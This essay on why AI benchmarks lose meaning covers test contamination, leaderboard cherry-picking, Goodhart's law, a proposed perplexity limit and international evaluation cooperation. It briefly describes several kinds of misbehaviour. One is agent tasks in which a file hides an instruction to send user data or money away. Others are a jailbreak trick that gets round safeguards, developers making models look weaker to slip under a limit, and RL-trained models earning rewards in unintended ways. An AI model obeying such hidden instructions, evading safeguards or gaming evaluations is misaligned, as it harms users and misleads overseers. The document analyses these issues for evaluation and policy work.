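Tests with definite answers are among the easiest for an outsider to check, but some have stopped being useful very quickly. The Spanish dollar, by comparison, lost about 5 per cent of its silver in three centuries. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro, which solved six of 48 problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them.

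The contrast is only partly fair to AI tests. A debased coin contains less precious metal than its issuer promised, but a saturated test can still be accurate, because a model that scores 97.6 per cent may really be able to solve nearly all such problems. The test is then like a kitchen scale that stops at five kilograms, which still weighs flour correctly but can't show which of two heavy suitcases weighs more.

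Debasement is more like a score rising faster than the ability behind it. This can happen because a developer trains or tunes a model towards the test, or because somebody publishes only the best of many results. On a chart, both look the same as real progress.

### Better models and better scores

FrontierMath is a good example of real progress, even though OpenAI paid for the test and could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the hidden ones. With so few problems the gap may be luck, but a model trained on the visible problems should have done better on those.

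That check covers an earlier model, not GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a result that no answer key could have contained. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 240 apart, and the model helped lower that figure to 186.

Training towards a test is easiest to see when somebody writes a new version of the test and compares the scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by as much as 8 percentage points in the published version of the paper. Scores tended to drop further for models that could more readily reproduce the old questions. The leading models' scores hardly dropped,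 so a public test doesn't always inflate scores.

Scores dropped much more on a cybersecurity test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI worried that these old flaws might have been in the models' training data, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39 per cent on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Memorisation may explain some of the drop, but the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues matched the difficulty of their two sets, so their smaller gap is better evidence of memorisation.

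Selective reporting can raise a developer's score without changing the model it releases. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on the site. The version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version the public could download, it ranked about thirtieth. LMArena tightened its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

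Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that a few large developers had tested many private versions on the site and published only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names, and the copies received different ratings.

As an invented example, suppose 27 versions are equally good and their ratings differ only by luck, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release should remove that bonus, but not the advantage of having learned from 27 attempts what kind of answer visitors like.

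LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and argued that it had not been unfair to developers who submitted fewer models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit", with different versions of the model used for different benchmarks.

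Publishing a best result is less harmful when the developer admits it. OpenAI states under GPT-6 Astra's scores that each is the highest the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort. It also included tests on which Anthropic's models did better, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent and Astra 57.2. A stronger remedy is to let someone else choose what to test, as when the chief assayer in Lima chose which of Potosí's coins to test.

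### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He was thinking of the link between interest rates and the growth of the money supply, which looked reliable until governments based policy on it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

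Goodhart's version is weaker and more useful. It concerns a correlation that people observed before anyone was trying to exploit it, and it describes a tendency. For an AI test, we can write

score = ability + everything else that raises the score.

Part of a score comes from things other than ability, such as memorised questions, a lucky choice of version and skill at pleasing the grader. While nobody is aiming at the test, this part may be small and similar for all models, so ranking models by score also ranks them by ability. Once money or reputation depends on the score, a developer has a reason to work on whatever raises it with the least effort. A model with 60 points from ability and 20 from other sources will then rank above one with 70 and 5.

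How badly a test suffers depends on how easily developers can raise their scores without improving the ability it is meant to measure. This is very easy on a test with public, multiple-choice questions, and much harder on hidden problems that demand original proofs. Coins had the same weakness when buyers checked only their weight, because the mint at Potosí could replace some of the silver with copper and keep the weight the same.

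### Why ability is getting harder to measure

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has no maximum score. But METR can only measure it with tasks long enough that the model often fails. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025.

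Longer tasks cost more because METR needs to know how long skilled people take. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert work.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. At that rate, the next year's tasks would need roughly 32,000 hours, and METR would have to find people willing to spend two months on one task.

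The other difficulty is that much important work has no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks, but measuring that improvement requires human judges, who cost money and disagree with one another.

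The AI tests that are easiest to check, and so most like an assay, are also the easiest to train towards, whereas assaying silver never made it easier to fake. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, developers can use an automatic check of a program or a sum to decide what to reward. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, which developers target and can check by machine, and warned that other abilities might not have sped up as much.

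### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure, drawing on *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist had argued eight days earlier for using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

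Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity is the same thing as the "loss" that researchers try to reduce in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

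Suppose a letter begins "Dear Sir", and each word is one token. The model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.5 and then, having seen "Dear", gives "Sir" 0.125. The log-perplexity is

−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.125) ÷ 2 = (0.693 + 2.079) ÷ 2 = 1.386,

and the perplexity is e^1.386 = 4. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

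OpenAI tests its models on code from its own business, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the models that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 47 per cent. That increase seems small given the difference in ability between a 2022 chatbot and a model that can do original mathematics.

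The measure has attractions as a standard. OpenAI has results on one fixed set of text for 13 models across four years, which is much longer than most benchmarks stay useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses these results to show that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra, who works at METR, calling perplexity a natural thing to track and set limits on.

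*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. A 0.01 fall in loss might make little difference to ability at one point on the scale and a great deal at another, so a loss that falls seven times faster does not mean that ability grows seven times faster. Anyone choosing where to set a limit would therefore be partly guessing what a model just short of it could do.

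### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. One reason is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind this point. They compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

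| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. OpenAI's chart supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

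Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much a limit would miss. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and estimated how their scores on the public index depended on perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 0.52.

If the same held for the leading developers, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, and there is good reason to doubt it, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

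Kaplan expects the same thing and thinks it could make models less safe. Under a limit, a developer might train a smaller model and then use much more reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to pursue whatever earns a reward. The model can learn to earn rewards in ways its developer did not intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Kaplan's post as saying that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then catch up quickly if the limit were lifted.

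Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. A developer near the limit wants its model to look worse than it is, which reverses the usual incentive. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises this objection with a deliberately silly example. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero and the test text contained one, its perplexity would be infinite, and it would never reach any limit.

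An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a milder version. If a developer trained a model to give a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred, its log-perplexity could rise by nearly 0.14, more than half the difference between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open problems. An auditor who could inspect the training data and retrain the model would have a fair chance of noticing. The Rupture Brief reports that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan wants evaluators inside the companies.

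Comparing results between companies is also a problem, but an easier one to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text, much as Chinese towns each had their own tael. Their models also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the second will have a 25 per cent higher log-perplexity. Evaluators can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of text.

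Pachocki had already admitted several of these weaknesses, including advances outside pretraining, and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". So the two companies are closer than they sound in the exchange. Kaplan would combine an index of finished models' abilities, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but a developer could game them too, by training a model to do badly on the index. Larsen and colleagues still supported a perplexity limit as one part of a wider scheme, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. That seems right to the extent that a partial limit does not persuade everyone that the problem is solved.

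### Renewing a test without losing the record

A stable coin let people compare prices across generations. In the 1780s, someone reading a contract from 1600 knew to within about 5 per cent how much silver a dollar had meant. Every remedy for a test that has lost its meaning makes scores harder to compare over time.

Replacing a test's questions restores its difficulty and removes any benefit from memorising the old ones, but the new scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. A reader who saw only GPT-6 Astra's scores of 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 39 per cent on the newer flaws might think the model had got worse. OpenAI reduced the confusion by testing GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions too. GPT-6 Astra led by 21.5 points on the old version, where it had reached the maximum score, and by 33.5 on the new one.

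Version numbers warn readers that scores from before and after a revision may not be comparable, but they don't make them comparable. When METR issued version 1.1 of its time horizon, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace of progress rose. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the old estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year, while recent models were improving about tenfold a year. Much of the difference may be real acceleration, but only running the same models on both versions can show how much came from the change of tasks. FrontierMath was also revised during the period when scores on it rose from 5 to 97.6 per cent.

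Statisticians can join versions together if enough models have taken both. Item response theory, which examiners developed for school tests, gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. In a common form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. Because *θ* belongs to the model and not to the test, models that took both versions put the old and new questions on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index works in this way. However, a reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version relies mostly on private benchmarks with few links to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A 149 on one index may not be a 149 on the other.

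Keeping questions secret preserves comparability best at first, since an evaluator can use the same questions for longer. But secrecy doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy as models really improve. Epoch AI hid some of Tier 4 even from the company that paid for it, and models still exhausted the tier in 14 months.

The remaining option is to standardise the procedure and let the questions change, which is roughly what METR does. It measures tasks in hours of skilled human work, so it can replace every task without changing the unit. Assayers had the same advantage, because they could compare a Carolus dollar with a Mexican one by the silver in each. But a gram of silver is the same in any coin, while an hour spent repairing software is not obviously equal to an hour spent designing an experiment. A common procedure therefore makes results from different years only roughly comparable,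 and only if the tasks stay similar in kind.

Evaluators could improve on this by running the same few reference models on every new version of a test. Models that anyone can download would work best, because no company can withdraw the copies that evaluators already have. But these models are less capable than the leading ones. They may solve almost nothing on the hardest new tests, and a score near zero is no more useful for comparing two versions than a score near 100.

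## Whether rival countries would accept the same tests

If anyone can download a reference model, two governments that distrust each other can each test their own copy. Spain's enemies could check its dollars in much the same way. The Dutch fought Spain for their independence until 1648, and their East India Company bought Asian goods with Spanish coin during the war. Britain was at war with Spain in 1797, when the Bank of England stamped George III's head on Spanish dollars. Neither country had to trust the Spanish Crown, because each could assay the coins itself and Spain could not alter a coin after it left the mint.

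An AI test can be just as independent of its author if the questions, the scoring code and the model are all public. A laboratory in Beijing can then run an American test on its own. But if the author hides the questions, or the developer keeps the model on its own servers, foreign laboratories have to trust someone else's report of the result. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually have hidden questions, a model kept on the developer's servers, or both.

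### Ten members and a common method

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has gone furthest towards common testing by governments. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. On 9 December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the present name and Britain's new role as coordinator. It attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping "safety" may also have made membership easier to defend in Washington, where the American institute had removed the word from its own name six months earlier.

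In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat, estimate the uncertainty in the result, and consider different languages and cultures. The points don't specify a test or a passing score, so agreeing to them required little of the members. The members left open how much information evaluators should share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it.

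In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed instructions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators comparing models score all the answers in the same way but, like OpenAI's guidance, lets them vary the setup to get the best performance from each model. Two institutes could therefore both follow the instructions and still get different scores for the same model.

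The guidance covers only existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. Defence ministries would probably care most about the omitted tests and be least willing to share them. AISI reports that the members will work on testing agents next.

### A joint test in nine languages

Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, had already tested AI agents together in their third joint exercise and published the results in July 2025. According to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

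*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Two unnamed models attempted the tasks. People marked the results, and two other models marked them separately as a test of automatic marking.

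The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one 23 per cent. English scores were slightly higher overall, but only because the larger model scored higher in English. Each model took the test once in each language. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate of 40 per cent by about eight points either way.

The automatic markers disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the marker and the language, and were usually more lenient. People also judged some identical records differently. One borderline question was whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some markers gave a pass or a fail even in unclear cases, while others more readily recorded that neither applied. A tool could also fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code.

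In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models on hacking puzzles. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On 45 of the 79 puzzles in one set, one of the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Two laboratories that each ran the model once on each of those puzzles could easily have reported different results without either making a mistake.

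Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked at who did what in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, so on the public record Kenya still relied on Singapore for the result. Canada, a much richer country, has no record of running a model in any of the three, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern.

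### China's tests and frameworks

China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 but does not belong to the network. China's best-established test concerns what chatbots may say. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination and unreliable answers. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

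Western governments could use the same scoring method as China, but not all of the same questions. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models and found more mixed results than many people assume. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Ozerov's scale counts agreement with Beijing's official positions as a "pro-China lean", so this answer shows little lean, but a Chinese regulator might well fail it.

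China's work on catastrophic risks has more in common with Western frameworks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross, much like the thresholds of American developers. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. It found that none had crossed a red line, but most had reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

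China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in other countries, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It links existing bodies such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that runs its own AI safety benchmark. A foreign government that wanted to compare test results with China would therefore have several possible partners, none of which clearly speaks for the state.

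### What the standards bodies have published

China, the United States and many European countries already write AI standards together in a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. The committee has an American secretariat and first met in Beijing in 2018. It has published a common terminology (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on managing risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work (ISO/IEC 42001).

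An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate means the company has a suitable system of policies and records and follows it. A buyer cannot learn from it what any model can do, just as a merchant could not assess a mint's coins from its account books.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a harder job, because their standards will carry legal weight under the AI Act. The European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the first one, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until that October. In November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were not ready. These countries share one law and still missed the deadline, so rivals with different laws would probably need longer.

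### Testing a rival's models

American evaluators do not need China's permission to test many of its best models, because the developers let anyone download them. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models that were about two months old, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI's scores for the two models suggest how both conclusions were possible:

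| Test | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Drawn from a public training site | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Hidden | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning) | Hidden | 63% | 46% |

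DeepSeek did nearly as well as Claude on the public tests and much worse on the hidden ones, which could mean it was trained towards the public tests. But both models scored so high in science and mathematics that those tests could hardly have shown a gap, and DeepSeek also did much worse on the hacking challenges, even though they come from a public site. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Still, a Chinese reader cannot inspect PortBench, a test that an American agency wrote and keeps private.

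The British and American institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Kimi K3's overall level was close to that of the leading closed models. Both findings could be right, since a model may be strong overall but weaker at hacking.

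American officials have also given Chinese developers reasons to distrust American testers. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. A Chinese laboratory could try to repeat the test on its own copy of the model, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Even the network's technical work has a political purpose for Washington. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation.

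The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If that is true, a good score on an ordinary test offers little reassurance. The report also has a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

Chinese evaluators cannot test American models on the same terms. The leading American models run on their developers' servers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the British and American institutes used American models with some safeguards switched off. American developers are unlikely to give a Chinese institute that kind of access.

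### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). An incident channel requires less trust than a common test, since each government decides what to report. It would still work better if both governments defined "incident" the same way.

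Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without explaining what they would be, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement issued after the talks contained that agreement. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

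None of the reported terms commits either country to a common test. Governments also have reasons to keep their own tests. Chinese companies have to pass a test of political content that American companies don't face at home. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, while California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A government that shares its secret test questions about biological weapons may reveal what it fears or knows, and it can no longer be sure that a rival's developers haven't trained their models on them.

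### Recognising and converting results

Countries can use each other's results without sharing tests. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts a certificate from the other's evaluator as if its own evaluator had issued it. About thirty countries do this with security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards, under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Since 2014, most of them have accepted foreign certificates only for the less demanding levels of testing. China has adopted the underlying standard, ISO/IEC 15408, as a national standard, but it does not belong to the arrangement, and neither side accepts the other's certificates.

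Conversion requires less trust. Moneychangers could price a Dutch coin in Spanish dollars because they could assay both. Evaluators could do something similar by running the same downloadable models on two tests. Suppose five models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on a Chinese hacking test and 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a British one. Then

British score = (⅔ × Chinese score) − 3.3.

If a new model scores 74 on the Chinese test, Britain can expect it to score about 46 on the British test, without either government having shown the other any questions. Real scores on the two tests would be less closely related, so the estimate would need a margin of error.

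The leading closed models may score higher than all the downloadable models used to work out a formula for converting scores between two countries' tests, and in that range the formula is mostly a guess. A developer could also make the conversion inaccurate by training a model for only one of the tests. Different coins could be converted by their silver content, but scores for political obedience and hacking skill have nothing similar in common, so no formula can convert one into the other.

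Governments that only want to know who is ahead can use a cruder conversion, the number of months by which one model trails another. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months covered five subjects rather than cyber alone, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. But a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release learns little from knowing that it is six months behind, especially if the leading model was already dangerous six months ago.

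### If a main evaluator withdrew

Even an American government test of a Chinese model depends on other people's work. To test DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the British institute's Inspect software, hidden tasks from ARC Prize and a science benchmark from OpenAI. In the joint exercise, the British led hacking tests that used CAISI's version of a public benchmark.

Some withdrawals would affect users much more than others. Inspect is open source, so evaluators could keep using and repairing it if Britain stopped paying for it. Hidden questions are harder to replace. If ARC Prize closed without passing on its secret tasks, nobody could run them on new models and compare the results with the old scores. Carolus dollars stayed useful for decades after the mints stopped making them, but AI tests have to keep up with new models.

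AI developers have already lost a shared source of test scores on a small scale. The company Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 downloadable models on a common set of benchmarks. The old results remained available, but developers of later models could no longer get a comparable score from the same independent source.

Poorer countries are more exposed to losing outside support. Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that all depended on time-limited grants, credits or partnerships. They recommend that institutes in joint exercises get their own multi-year access to the models and keep the right to use the tools and data they helped build. If a leading institute then withdrew, the others could at least run the existing tests on new models.
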